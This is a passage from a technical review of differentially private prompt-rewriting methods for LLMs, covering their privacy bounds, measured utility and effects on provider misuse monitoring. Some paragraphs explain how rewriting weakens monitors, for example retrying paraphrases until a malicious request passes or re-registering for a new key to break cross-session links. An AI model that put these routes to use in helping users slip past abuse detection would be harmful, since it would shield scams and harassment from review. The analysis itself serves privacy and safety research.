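| 0.5 | 24% | 1.5 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 46% | 2.8 | 1% |
| 3 | 91% | 5.4 | 55% |

Even at ε = 0.5, 94% of replacements are within five places of the original word. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, sentences that Meisenbacher and colleagues rewrote at ε = 1 scored 0.66 on average, compared with 0.11 for TEM and 0.08 for the algorithm of Feyisetan and colleagues. The software is at least 15 times faster than the earlier methods and runs on an ordinary laptop.

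The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because ε now applies to positions on a list instead of distances between embeddings. Meisenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same ε does not mean the same privacy. The list can also put two synonyms thousands of positions apart, because the software must jump elsewhere once it has used up a word's close neighbours. The guarantee then puts no useful limit on how well someone can tell the synonyms apart.

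Their own attack test suggests modest protection. A classifier guessed the gender of online reviewers with 74.3% accuracy from the original text, 71.1% from text rewritten at ε = 1, and 74.1% at ε = 3.

*CluSanT* (Awon, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to keep many poor substitutes from outweighing a good one. If "Lyon" is 20 times as likely to replace "Paris" as any one of 1,000 less suitable candidates, the device will still choose "Lyon" only 2% of the time. CluSanT therefore groups similar candidates into clusters. The device first draws a cluster, usually the one that contains the original term, and then draws a replacement from it.

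CluSanT gives the other clusters a small probability, so it satisfies metric LDP, unlike CusText+, which uses separate word lists. Raising a setting called k shrinks this probability by multiplying the distances between clusters, which makes the device more likely to choose the right cluster. As with any rescaling of distances, this also loosens the privacy bound. CluSanT formally satisfies metric LDP at any value of k, but as k rises, a provider can more easily tell that the original was a city and not a profession.

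CluSanT also replaces only the terms that someone has marked as sensitive. Awon and colleagues designed their tests around European court judgments in which human annotators had marked names, places and other identifying details. If CluSanT were applied to a prompt, it would leave most of the request unchanged, so a misuse monitor could read it much as before. However, the privacy guarantee would not cover any sensitive details left unmarked.

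### Testing a prompt before sending it

A user can't easily predict from ε alone whether a rewritten prompt will still be useful. Carpentier and colleagues designed a system to check this on the user's device or the employer's server. Like InferDPT, it rewrites only the document and not the instruction. A small language model then performs the task on both the original and the rewritten document. A statistical model uses the results to predict how well the provider's larger model would do. If the predicted performance is poor, the document stays on the device and the user gets the small model's answer.

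They tested the system on summaries and French translations of news articles, with Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the larger models, both now well behind current ones. Their main finding was that no model could produce anything useful at ε = 35, a value considered no protection under ordinary differential privacy. This finding depends heavily on the embeddings. With Llama's 4,096-dimensional embeddings, summaries were useless from ε = 1 to ε = 250, where the rewriting changed 99.9% of tokens. With BART's 1,024 dimensions, results began to improve above ε = 25 and levelled off at about 75.

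Results also varied between documents. With Llama's embeddings at ε = 500, a fifth of the summaries scored below 0.25 for similarity to the original article, and another fifth scored above 0.62. When the system predicted quality from ε alone, it overestimated quality for 25% of the translation prompts it would have sent to Gemini. Adding the small model's results cut this to 5% in the best case. The average saving across both tasks was about 10% of prompts.

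The check weakens privacy, because the decision to send a prompt depends on the original text. Carpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the system as a whole is therefore not differentially private, but argue that the provider learns little about a long document from the decision. The check would probably also make monitoring easier, since only documents whose meaning has survived reach the provider. The provider would never see the other documents or the small model's answers.

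### What reaches the provider

All methods that replace each word separately preserve the number of words and their order. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, point out that this breaks the guarantee for texts of different lengths. A six-word prompt always produces a six-word output, which a seven-word prompt can never produce, so no finite ε can cover the pair. Feyisetan and colleagues prove their guarantee only for texts of equal length.

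A monitor could exploit the fixed length, since an 80-word phishing template stays 80 words long whichever account sends it. Suppose the provider has grouped 50 copies, each rewritten separately by 1-Diffractor at ε = 1 with a single word list. At each position, the original word should appear in about 23 copies and each word next to it on the list in about 8. Taking the most common word at each position would recover most of the template, even though no two copies match.

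Mattern and colleagues also object that the metric hides how quickly the privacy loss grows with length. In their example, one writer puts the time first, as in "Today I feel great", and another puts "today" at the end. The metric compares the texts position by position, so moving the word creates a mismatch in all four positions. In "Today I feel great and will get a coffee", the same move creates nine mismatches. The permitted ratio between the two writers is therefore much larger for the longer sentence, although ε is the same and the sentence reveals nothing more about their style.

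Grammar suffers because the device replaces each word independently of the words around it. Mattern and colleagues tested the algorithm of Feyisetan and colleagues with 50-dimensional embeddings and found that 17.3% of words changed part of speech at ε = 8, for example from noun to adjective. At ε = 10, 7.8% did.

The words that matter most to a request can disappear while the more general ones around them survive. Asghar and colleagues rewrote a short note about a patient using 100-dimensional embeddings at ε = 10. "Diagnosed with depression" became "diagnosed with evanston", but "patient", "clinic", "medication" and "therapy" were unchanged. A provider could tell that the note was about someone's health, and perhaps mental health, but could not read the diagnosis. When they asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar, it wrote that the patient had been diagnosed in Evanston. The corrected text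 was fluent but wrong, and a monitor would have no sign that anything was missing. In a request about misuse, the lost word could be the name of a poison or a piece of malware.

Very rare words, such as some surnames and product names, may be missing from the vocabulary, in which case the device has no embedding to add noise to. Leaving the word unchanged exposes it, and deleting it changes the length of the text, which the guarantee doesn't allow. Carpentier and colleagues switched to token embeddings for this reason, since a language model can build any word out of tokens.

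Sentence structure can also help identify the writer. Mattern and colleagues took film reviews by ten prolific users and trained a classifier to identify the author, scoring it on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 on the original reviews and 0.20 on reviews rewritten at ε = 8, but 0.79 after they retrained it on rewritten reviews. A retrained sentiment classifier scored 0.37, down from 0.71 on the original text, so the rewriting had damaged what the reviews said more than the authors' style. Picking one author out of ten is far easier than picking one out of millions, but a provider that receives rewritten prompts every day would have plenty of text for retraining. The same technique might help it link several accounts to one operator.

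Mattern and colleagues concluded that a language model should paraphrase the whole text instead, so that the output doesn't have to keep the original length and word order. Meisenbacher and colleagues accept the criticisms about length and grammar, but argue that speed also matters if people are to use these tools on ordinary computers. Awon and colleagues reply that replacing words can complement paraphrasing, and that some texts, such as legal documents, need to keep their exact syntax. They add that careful clustering can prevent some of the grammatical errors, for instance by putting "Britain" and "British" in separate clusters.

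## Rewriting whole sentences with a language model

Mattern and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on pairs of paraphrases so that it could paraphrase whole texts. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) drops this training step. Its method, DP-Prompt, prompts a general-purpose model to paraphrase the text and randomises the model's choice of each token.

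### How sampling becomes a private choice

The user's device repeats four steps until the paraphrase is complete:

1. It gives a local language model the original prompt, an instruction such as "Paraphrase of the document:", and whatever it has written of the paraphrase so far.
2. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token.
3. The software clips the scores to a fixed range, so that none falls below b₁ or rises above b₂.
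4. It draws the next token at random, with a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature.

Chatbots commonly choose tokens this way too, apart from the clipping, which limits how much the original prompt can affect each draw. Suppose the user had written a completely different prompt. A token's score could differ by at most b₂ − b₁, so its weight, e^(score/T), could differ by a factor of at most e^((b₂ − b₁)/T). The token's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and that sum could differ by the same factor in the opposite direction. The two factors multiply, which gives

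ε per token = 2(b₂ − b₁)/T

The guarantee requires every token in the vocabulary to remain possible. Many programs sample only from the 40 highest-scoring tokens, which breaks the guarantee just as CusText+'s separate word lists do. Utpala and colleagues tested this shortcut on film reviews with a 7-billion-parameter model at T = 1.75. It raised a sentiment classifier's score from 0.36 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect, but also raised an author-identification score from 0.05 to 0.27, because the unlikely tokens that garbled the reviews had also obscured who wrote them.

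### What a budget of 67 allows

With scores from 0 to 1, the budget is 2/T per token, or 1.33 at T = 1.5, so a paraphrase of 50 tokens uses about 67 in total. The guarantee then allows one original prompt to be up to e^66.7, or about 9 × 10^28, times as likely as another to produce the same paraphrase. If the provider initially put the odds that a user wrote a particular prompt at one in a trillion trillion, the paraphrase could raise those odds to 90,000 to 1 in favour without violating the guarantee.

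The privacy guarantee stops meaningfully limiting misuse detection within the first few tokens. At ε = 1.33 per token and a false-positive rate of 1%, the highest possible true-positive rate is 55% after three tokens and 99.5% after four. Even the exact composition formula gives a limit of practically 100% for 50 tokens.

A budget of 1.33 per token should still produce gibberish, because the model chooses almost at random. FLAN-T5, a family of open models from Google, has about 32,000 tokens, and at this budget none can have a probability above about 0.006%. Yet Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025), in *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*, report much more coherent output. A news story about Elvis Presley's 70th birthday became "The UK reclaim Johnny Cash's top rank with Chinaborg Safari around Jet Windsor."

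The most likely explanation is that the software never rescaled the scores. *Just Rewrite It Again*, whose ε of 137 comes from the original scores, used the same model and temperature and got almost identical attack results. A classifier for identifying which of ten people wrote a Yelp review scored 17.1 out of 100 at the supposed ε of 1.33 and 17.9 at 137. After retraining on rewritten reviews, it scored 19.0 and 18.8. The 2025 paper's pseudocode for another method also divides the scores by the temperature without rescaling them. If DP-Prompt ran the same way, 50 tokens used a privacy budget of nearly 6,900 rather than 67.

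### What survives a paraphrase

Utpala and colleagues got their best results with GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. At T = 1.5, a classifier judged the sentiment of the paraphrased reviews as accurately as that of the originals. Author identification on film reviews fell by 54%, but by only 10% when the attacker had trained on paraphrases. On Yelp reviews, the reductions were 73% and 24%.

However, GPT-3.5 runs on OpenAI's servers, so the user would have to send OpenAI the original text. Utpala and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats the purpose of hiding it from providers. OpenAI's service also didn't expose the scores, so the software couldn't clip them and nobody could calculate ε. None of the six open models they tried matched GPT-3.5, even at T = 0.75. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and a current model on the user's device would probably paraphrase much better.

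Better paraphrasing doesn't necessarily hide facts. GPT-3.5 reworded and reordered a restaurant review but kept the $8 cocktail, the $3.25 club soda and the tuna with portabello "fries". Utpala and colleagues warn that postcodes and bank details could survive in the same way. Soze's name, age and salary might therefore reach the provider even if the paraphrase disguises his writing style.

### Noise on the document or on one masked word

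Igamberdiev and Habernal's *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* describes DP-BART, which adds noise before the model starts writing. BART's encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into text. A 20-token text becomes a list of 15,360 numbers. DP-BART clips each number to between −0.1 and 0.1, so the distance between any two lists is at most 2 × 0.1 × √15,360, or about 24.8. It then adds enough noise to mask a difference of that size.

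At ε = 500, the noise on each number has a standard deviation of about 0.95, more than nine times the largest value the number can have. The decoder can still recover some information because it works from thousands of numbers. Setting 76% of the numbers to zero reduces the standard deviation of the noise on the rest to about 0.66. Igamberdiev and Habernal also trained the decoder on noisy versions of public text. At ε = 500, a classifier that sorted voice-assistant commands by purpose scored 0.65 with both changes and less than 0.15 without them.

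The method stops working long before the privacy guarantee becomes useful. On Amazon reviews, the improved version's sentiment score fell from 0.82 at ε = 250 to 0.33 at ε = 100. Igamberdiev and Habernal call the bound at ε = 250 very weak and acknowledge that their privacy budgets are too high for real-world use.

*DP-MLM* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues, 2024) returns to replacing one word at a time, but with a model that uses the whole sentence as context. The software hides a word, and a masked language model, which was trained to fill gaps in text, scores the candidates. The software then clips the scores and draws a word as DP-Prompt does. It also gives the model a complete copy of the original sentence to keep the replacements relevant. In the paper's example, "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The kitten slept on the pillow" with the copy, and "A boy sat across the bench" without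 it.

DP-MLM changes the text more gradually than DP-Prompt as the budget grows. At ε = 10 per token, DP-Prompt's output scored between 0.04 and 0.07 for similarity to the original across four datasets, so it was almost unrelated. At ε = 100 it scored as high as 0.93, close to a copy. DP-MLM scored between 0.10 and 0.17 at ε = 10 and between 0.65 and 0.69 at ε = 100.

The gradual change comes with weaker anonymity. In a ten-author identification test at ε = 10, a retrained classifier scored 62.4 on DP-MLM's output and 18.7 on DP-Prompt's, compared with 87.2 on the original reviews. By default, DP-MLM leaves common words such as "the" unchanged and keeps the original sentence structure, which probably makes the author easier to identify. The privacy guarantee also doesn't cover the unchanged words.

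DP-Prompt, DP-BART and DP-MLM all use plain LDP instead of metric LDP. DP-BART's ε covers the whole document, while the other two methods apply an ε to each token and add them up. Plain LDP doesn't account for the distance between inputs, so the software must hide whether a user asked about mortgages or malware as thoroughly as whether they earn 500,000 or 510,000. This is a large part of why the methods need such high privacy budgets.

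### Ten paraphrases and a list of words to avoid

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *DP-GTR*, try to remove the revealing words that survive paraphrasing. Their system works in three stages:

1. It uses DP-Prompt to paraphrase the original prompt ten times.
2. It counts the words in the paraphrases, ignoring common ones, and lists the ten most frequent. It also picks the paraphrase with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Fluent text usually has a low perplexity.
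3. It asks a language model to write a new question based on that paraphrase while avoiding the ten listed words.

The list contains words that keep coming back despite the randomness, because these are probably names, places or other details specific to the user. The third instruction therefore includes the words the user most needs to hide, so it has to stay on the device.

Li, Fan and colleagues tested the system on 200 questions from CommonsenseQA, which offers five possible answers to each question, and 200 from PFL-DocVQA, which asks about the contents of documents. They measured leakage by how many words the original and rewritten questions shared, and usefulness by whether GPT-3.5 could still answer correctly. The table gives their results with GPT-3.5 as the rewriter and temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. All scores are out of 100.

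| Dataset | Method | Word overlap with original question | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFL-DocVQA | DP-Prompt | 56.9 | 45.9 |
| PFL-DocVQA | DP-GTR | 43.9 | 43.2 |
| PFL-DocVQA | DP-GTR, noisy word list | 47.3 | 43.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | DP-Prompt | 49.7 | 62.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | DP-GTR | 30.0 | 54.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | DP-GTR, noisy word list | 35.1 | 53.6 |

On the document questions, DP-GTR cut the overlap by 13 points and lost less than three points of answer quality, but on CommonsenseQA it lost almost nine. The version with a noisy word list did slightly worse. The privacy guarantee didn't require that noise, because counting words in paraphrases that are already private is post-processing, which doesn't weaken the guarantee.

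In separate tests across a range of temperatures, DP-MLM, the GPT-2 paraphraser and DP-Prompt with a small FLAN-T5 model all leaked little, but they damaged the questions too much for them to get useful answers. These methods had looked more promising in sentiment tests, which are much easier to pass. Li, Fan and colleagues point out that "!!!!!" could count as a successful paraphrase of an enthusiastic film review, because it hides the author and still sounds positive.

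Low word overlap with the original doesn't guarantee privacy, because a rewritten question could avoid every word of a diagnosis and still describe the illness clearly. Generating ten paraphrases uses ten times the formal privacy budget of generating one. Li, Fan and colleagues calculate ε as 12.9 per token for Llama 3.1 8B at T = 1.5, so ten paraphrases of 20 tokens each use a total of 2,580.

### Rewriting without noise

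Meisenbacher and colleagues built PrivFill, which has no formal guarantee, to find out how much damage the noise causes. For each sentence in a document, it removes that sentence and asks a language model to guess what belongs in the gap, using the original text around it. It then joins the guesses together. A one-sentence prompt would leave the model with no surrounding text to use.

They compared PrivFill with DP-BART and DP-Prompt on BBC news articles, with a classifier that sorted the results into five topics.

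| Version of the articles | Similarity to original | Perplexity | Topic score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 24 | 98.5 |
| PrivFill | 0.80 | 27 | 98.2 |
| DP-BART, ε = 1000 | 0.45 | 11 | 89.4 |
| DP-BART, ε = 500 | 0.17 | 24 | 46.7 |
| DP-Prompt, T = 1.0 | 0.59 | 809 | 88.2 |
| DP-Prompt, T = 1.5 | 0.20 | 9,895 | 29.3 |

Part of PrivFill's advantage comes from filling gaps instead of paraphrasing, since paraphrasing tends to shorten a long article to a line or two. To separate this effect from that of the sampling method, Meisenbacher and colleagues also ran PrivFill with DP-Prompt's random sampling. At T = 1.0, similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.65 and perplexity rose to 309; at T = 1.5, they were 0.35 and 6,856.

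PrivFill protected authors less well on Yelp reviews, where a retrained author classifier scored 67.1 on its output, compared with 61.1 for DP-BART at ε = 1000 and about 19 for DP-Prompt. It did better than DP-BART on work emails by 28 Enron employees, where the classifier scored 45.9 on the originals, 18.3 on PrivFill's versions and 23.4 on DP-BART's at ε = 1000. PrivFill is also poor at hiding a document's subject, because the surrounding sentences reveal it, and its versions of the Elvis story name him repeatedly.

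### Losing the author and losing the request

A paraphrase can hide who wrote a text without hiding what it is about. In *With Privacy, Size Matters*, a classifier identified the topic of news articles with 94.5% accuracy from the originals and 92.5% after DP-Prompt had rewritten them at T = 1.5. At the same temperature, accuracy at identifying the author of a Yelp review from 50 candidates fell from 63.5% to 20.7%, even with a retrained classifier. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time, so some trace of the author remained. When the classifier was trained on only a tenth of the reviews, its accuracy was 3.6%, which suggests that a provider with a long history of someone's paraphrased prompts would identify the author more accurately than one with only a few.

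Losing personal style mainly affects cross-session monitoring. A provider would find it harder to recognise one operator behind several accounts by the way they write. It also couldn't recover a shared phishing template by comparing the copies word by word, as it could with 1-Diffractor, because separate paraphrases differ in length and word order. It could still group the copies by meaning. A monitor that checks one prompt at a time doesn't rely on the author's style, although guard models may react differently to new wording.

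A paraphrase could keep a prompt's topic but change the request. "How do I secure this router?" and "How do I break into this router?" have the same topic, and a news classifier would put both under technology. The tests above give little evidence about whether a paraphrase would preserve the difference.

DP-BART can produce readable text whose meaning is far from the original. At ε = 1000, it turned the Elvis story into an account of a three-day event in the UK celebrating the Beatles. The text is repetitive, but most of its sentences are grammatical, and nothing in them points to Elvis. On the BBC articles as a whole, DP-BART's output at this setting had a lower perplexity than the originals, so a provider that used perplexity to look for damaged prompts would miss these. It would easily spot DP-Prompt's output at a high temperature.

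A second rewrite can remove even those visible signs. *Just Rewrite It Again* privately rewrites 100,000 public web texts and trains a model to recover the originals from the results. The user's device then runs this model on the user's privately rewritten text, which uses no further privacy budget. With DP-BART at ε = 625, the second rewrite cut a retrained classifier's author-identification score from 50.1 to 26.3, while similarity to the original stayed at 0.31. The sample outputs read more smoothly, but the model can invent plausible details in place of those the noise destroyed.

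If paraphrasing changes the meaning of a malicious user's request, the user can see that the answer is wrong and try again, with a new random paraphrase or a higher privacy budget, until the request gets through. This drift in meaning could also make an innocent question look like misuse. A human reviewer who opened the flagged prompt would then judge the user on sentences that the user's software wrote.

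## Hiding only names and numbers: the Prεεmpt system

A paraphrase can change what the user asked for. Prεεmpt avoids this by replacing only names, identifiers and personal figures, and copying every other word as the user wrote it. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues released a preprint in April 2025 and presented the system at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026.

### From the prompt to the decrypted reply

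When a user registers, the software creates a secret key for them, and the user chooses a privacy budget ε. Each prompt then goes through five steps:

1. A named-entity recogniser, a model that finds names, amounts and similar items in text, labels the sensitive parts of the prompt. It takes context into account, so it should label 53 as an age in "My age is 53 years" and as a street number in "I stay at 53 Broadway Street".
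2. The software separates names and identifiers, such as card numbers, phone numbers and IP addresses, from figures that the model has to calculate with, such as ages, salaries and medical readings.
3. It encrypts the names and identifiers with FPE and adds metric-LDP noise to the figures, dividing the budget equally among them.
4. The provider's model answers the rewritten prompt.
5. The recogniser labels the reply, and the software decrypts the names and identifiers in it.

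In an example from Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, "Adam earns $80000, and Bob earns $60000" becomes "Jane earns $82744, and Will earns $58634". The user asks who earns more, the model answers "Jane", and the device changes this to "Adam". The key can't remove the noise from the salaries, so if the model quoted Jane's salary, the user would read that Adam earns $82,744.

The device needs only the key to decrypt a reply, however many prompts the user has sent. A lookup table of substitutes would grow with every new name and keep personal details on the device indefinitely. But without a record of which names it replaced, the software may make a mistake if the reply mentions someone who wasn't in the prompt, such as the author of a book on pensions, and "decrypt" that name into a different one. The user can prevent this by giving the software the original prompt again, so that it decrypts only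 the names that appeared there.

### Turning one name into another

FPE shuffles a set of valid values, and the key determines the shuffle. For social security numbers, the set is all nine-digit numbers. For names, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had to construct a set from 1,000 European first names and 1,000 last names. They numbered each list from 000 to 999, so that a full name corresponds to a six-digit number. The device encrypts this number into another six-digit number and looks up the matching first and last names.

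If a name isn't on the lists, the device replaces the last entries with it. "Kaiser Soze" would then become number 999999. Any other unlisted person who appeared alone in a later prompt would get the same number, and therefore the same substitute if the key were the same. To turn the substitute back into "Soze", the device needs the altered lists or the original prompt as well as the key.

The model uses the substitutes well only if they have the right format. In a test with 31 questions about documents, GPT-4 answered all of them correctly when the software used FPE. It answered 77% correctly when the substitutes had the wrong format, such as an eight-digit postcode in place of a five-digit one, and 71% when they were random strings. Even FPE can produce an impossible value if the software defines the format too loosely. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of an IP address that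 becomes 97.381.64.35, which is invalid because no part of an IPv4 address can exceed 255.

Some kinds of information have too few possible values to encrypt safely. There are only about 195 countries, for example, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say that country names need another method. Other items can't change without spoiling the answer. If a user asks about a product by its code, a substitute code would point the model to a different product, so the user has to exempt the code.

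### An age of 50 at ε = 0.5

For a figure x, the device considers every value i in an allowed range and chooses one at random, with

p(i) proportional to e^(−ε|x − i|/2)

Soze's prompt contains two figures, his age and his salary. With a budget of 1 for the prompt, each gets ε = 0.5. His true age of 50 has a weight of 1, 49 and 51 each have a weight of 0.78, and 55 has a weight of 0.29. If we ignore the ends of the range, the weights add up to 8.04, so the device reports 50 about 12% of the time. About 75% of reports fall within five years of his true age, and about 93% fall within ten.

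Metric LDP allows the probability of any report to differ by at most a factor of e^(0.5 × distance) between two true ages. The rule uses only half the budget in the exponent because the other half covers changes in the total of the weights, which shifts near the ends of the range, where ages have fewer neighbours. In the middle of the range the total hardly varies, so the protection is stronger than the guarantee requires.

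| Two possible ages | Largest ratio the guarantee allows | Actual largest ratio | How often the best guesser picks the right age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 51 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 50 and 52 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50 and 60 | 148 | 12 | 86% |
| 50 and 70 | 22,026 | 148 | 96% |

The last column assumes the guesser initially considers both ages equally likely. A provider would struggle to tell 50 from 52, but could nearly always tell 50 from 70.

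For salaries, the user has to decide how large a difference to hide. At ε = 0.5 per dollar, the noise averages only about four dollars, which hides almost nothing. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues recommend dividing ε by the largest difference the user wants to hide. To hide differences of up to $5,000, Soze would use ε = 0.0001 per dollar, and the noise would average about $20,000, or 4% of his salary. To hide differences of up to $50,000, the noise would average about $200,000, which would make the retirement advice much less useful.

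The same choice affects the question about Adam and Bob. If each salary gets a privacy budget of 0.0001 per dollar, the noise reverses their order about 28% of the time. The model would then answer "Will", and the user would see the wrong man's name even though the device decrypted the answer correctly.

### Keeping linked figures consistent

Adding noise separately to a monthly salary and an annual salary would produce two figures that contradict each other. The software uses a note called the helper string, which describes how figures depend on one another. The user can write it, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that a local language model could generate it.

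Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe a prompt with a monthly salary of $5,000, an annual salary of $60,000, annual deductions of $10,000 and a taxable income of $50,000. The software adds noise only to the monthly salary and the deductions, which become $5,200 and $9,800. From these it calculates an annual salary of $62,400 and a taxable income of $52,600. The calculations are post-processing, so they use no extra budget. Each noisy figure therefore gets half the budget instead of a quarter, and needs less noise.

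Without a helper string, the privacy guarantee still holds, but the model may have to reason from contradictory figures. Relationships between names are harder to preserve. If the software replaces "Paris" and "France" in "Paris is the capital of France", it should choose another capital and its country. The current version can do this only if the user specifies the relationship.

### A theorem that rules nothing out

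Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define privacy through a guessing game. An attacker submits two prompts with the same structure, such as two versions of Soze's question with different names, ages and salaries. The software picks one at random and returns a rewritten version, and the attacker guesses which prompt it came from. The attacker's advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus 1, so it is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for always guessing correctly.

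The main theorem bounds the advantage by e^(lε) plus a negligible term for the chance of breaking the encryption, where l is the largest difference between corresponding figures. Since e^(lε) is at least 1 and the advantage can't exceed 1, the theorem would also hold for software that sent every figure unchanged. The bound appears in the preprint and again in the conference version, including in a second theorem that allows for recogniser errors.

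The sampling rule does satisfy metric LDP, however, and a useful bound follows from the limits on true-positive and false-positive rates derived earlier. If ε × distance, added up over all the figures that differ, comes to E, the advantage is at most

(e^E − 1)/(e^E + 1)

For ages 50 and 52 at ε = 0.5, E is 1 and the bound is 0.46, so the attacker can guess correctly at most 73% of the time. For ages 50 and 70, E is 10 and the bound is 0.9999. Encryption protects the names, and this protection doesn't depend on ε.

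### Translation, retrieval and long documents

The experiments mostly used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both far behind current models. Translation is an easy case for Prεεmpt, because a translator rarely needs to know whose name is in a sentence. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used single sentences with one or two personal details each and scored the translations by their similarity to a reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested PAPILLON, an earlier system in which a local language model writes a new prompt without the personal details. These are the scores with GPT-4o:

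| Language | Hidden detail | Original sentence | Prεεmpt | PAPILLON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Name | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.175 |
| German | Age | 0.243 | 0.231 | 0.135 |
| German | Amount of money | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.153 |
| French | Name | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.290 |
| French | Age | 0.480 | 0.479 | 0.409 |
| French | Amount of money | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.299 |

Prεεmpt lost little in any row, and with Gemini 1.5 it scored slightly higher than the originals in five of the six. But to measure the effect of the rewriting alone, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues looked up the substitute names and amounts in the translations instead of relying on the recogniser to find them, which is a difficult step. They encrypted amounts of money in this test, since a translator doesn't calculate with them, and 6.07 could become 7728491.89. The recogniser had trouble spotting such odd figures.

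In the retrieval tests, GPT-4 answered questions about short documents it had generated. For example, it had to say which of two credit cards had the higher balance, or when an order would arrive. All its answers were correct, but there were only 20 comparison questions and 30 factual ones. Prεεmpt added noise to the balances at ε = 1. If the software counted in single dollars, the noise would have averaged about two dollars, too little to reverse most comparisons.

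The long-document test used book and film summaries averaging 534 words, with the character names encrypted. After decryption, GPT-4o's answers had a similarity of 0.934 to its answers from the original summaries, so the model could follow a story under false names. The score was 0.523 without decryption and 0.146 for answers to unrelated questions.

The recogniser found 92% of the characters' names in these summaries, which had about eight each. If each miss was independent of the others, roughly half the summaries would have kept at least one real name. The recogniser also missed some substitutes in the replies, including "Paradise Arnoldo", so the user would have seen the false name. The same kind of recogniser had scored close to 100% on test data from the collection used to train it, which suggests that such scores overstate how well it works on other text.

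The financial questions were much more sensitive to noise. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-4o company reports, asked it to do a series of calculations, and added noise to every number except the years.

| ε | Median error | Error exceeded by a quarter of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 441% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 99% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 87% |
| No noise | 0% | 1,267% |

An error of 2.4% might be acceptable in a rough forecast, but not in accounting. The Prεεmpt paper suggests that noise reduced the largest errors by steadying the model's behaviour. The last column shows that GPT-4o got many of the questions badly wrong even with the original figures, so its results are a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by protecting privacy.

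### PAPILLON rewrites the request too

PAPILLON scored lower on translation partly because it changed the task. In one example, the user asked for a German translation of a sentence that was about minors sentenced to death in Iran and named a 16-year-old girl. The local model instead wrote a prompt asking for information about international policy on sentencing minors. A misuse monitor would have checked a question the user never asked. With Prεεmpt, it would have checked the translation request with a different name.

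PAPILLON also left many details visible. On the long documents, 80% of the prompts it wrote still named characters, although it sent only a question and not the summary. The provider's model could often answer because it already knew the story. In the translation tests, PAPILLON missed 29% of personal details and Prεεmpt missed 3%. The conference version gives their "average leakage" as 71% and 97%, but the preprint shows that these are the shares of details each system identified. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a better setup might have improved PAPILLON's results.

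### What a misuse monitor keeps and loses

Suppose a user asks for a message to Anna Keller, a retired teacher, that claims to come from her bank and urges her to move her savings to a new account. The prompt includes the account number and a phone number for her to call. After Prεεmpt rewrites the prompt, the provider sees a request for the same message to Jane Morris, with a different account number and phone number.

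A classifier that recognises this kind of fraud should still flag the prompt, because the false claim, the pressure and the request for money remain in the user's own words. The provider can read the model's reply just as easily. Metric LDP does not limit detection here, because it is applied only to the figures. If other accounts send the same template, the provider can group them by the wording around the names, which is much easier than matching randomised words or paraphrases.

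The provider loses the evidence that depends on real identities. It can't warn Anna Keller, or find out that someone reported the phone number after an earlier scam. If 40 accounts write to her, the provider sees 40 different names, because each account has its own key. The provider would still have evidence about the senders, such as their payment cards.

This loss matters most when the wording is ambiguous, as with the script aimed at an encrypted IP address. A bank employee or a scammer might ask for a polite message inviting Anna Keller to call about her account, and the real phone number could be the only way to tell which one is asking.

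Substitutes can also mislead a monitor. A random name may match someone on a watchlist, and nothing in the prompt shows that it is a substitute. A provider looking for stolen card data might check whether the numbers are valid, since the last digit of a real card number is a checksum of the others. FPE can preserve this property, but if the software doesn't require it, only about one substitute in ten will pass the check, and a list of stolen cards could look like random digits.

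Because the key stays the same within an account, the provider can still do some monitoring across sessions. A user who asks for 200 hostile messages about a former partner will usually give the same name each time, and the provider will see 200 messages about one person. The link breaks if the user switches between a full name and a first name, because the software encrypts them as different people. A user who wants to avoid detection could also register again to get a new key.

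Reusing the same false name also reduces privacy. If Soze asks about his retirement 30 times, the provider sees one false name with 30 separately randomised ages. At ε = 0.5 for each report, the average of those ages will usually fall within two years of his real age, 50.

Adding noise to numbers could hide misuse when the number itself matters. For example, many providers apply stricter rules to content about minors. If ages run from 10 to 99, as in the translation tests, then at ε = 0.5 the device would report a 15-year-old as 18 or over about 30% of the time and a 20-year-old as under 18 about 24% of the time. A monitor could look for other signs of age, such as a mention of school, but it couldn't rely on the number.

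### LLM-Redactor's comparison of eight techniques

Redaction with labelled placeholders is simpler than encryption and gives the provider less information for linking requests. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) presents software that replaces an email address with a marker such as EMAIL_1 and restores it in the reply. The marker shows a monitor that something is missing, so the monitor won't mistake a false name for a real one. The same address gets the same marker throughout a prompt, but the software discards its list of replacements after each request. A monitor therefore can't tell whether EMAIL_1 today is the same person as EMAIL_1 yesterday, which Prεεmpt's fixed key would often reveal.

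Agyemang and colleagues set out to compare eight techniques on 1,300 artificial prompts containing 4,014 sensitive details. They fully tested four: answering on the device, redaction, rephrasing with a local model, and random word substitution. For the other four (specialised secure hardware, splitting the model between the device and a server, and two cryptographic methods), they mostly built simulations or small demonstrations, which give little evidence of how well these techniques would work in practice.

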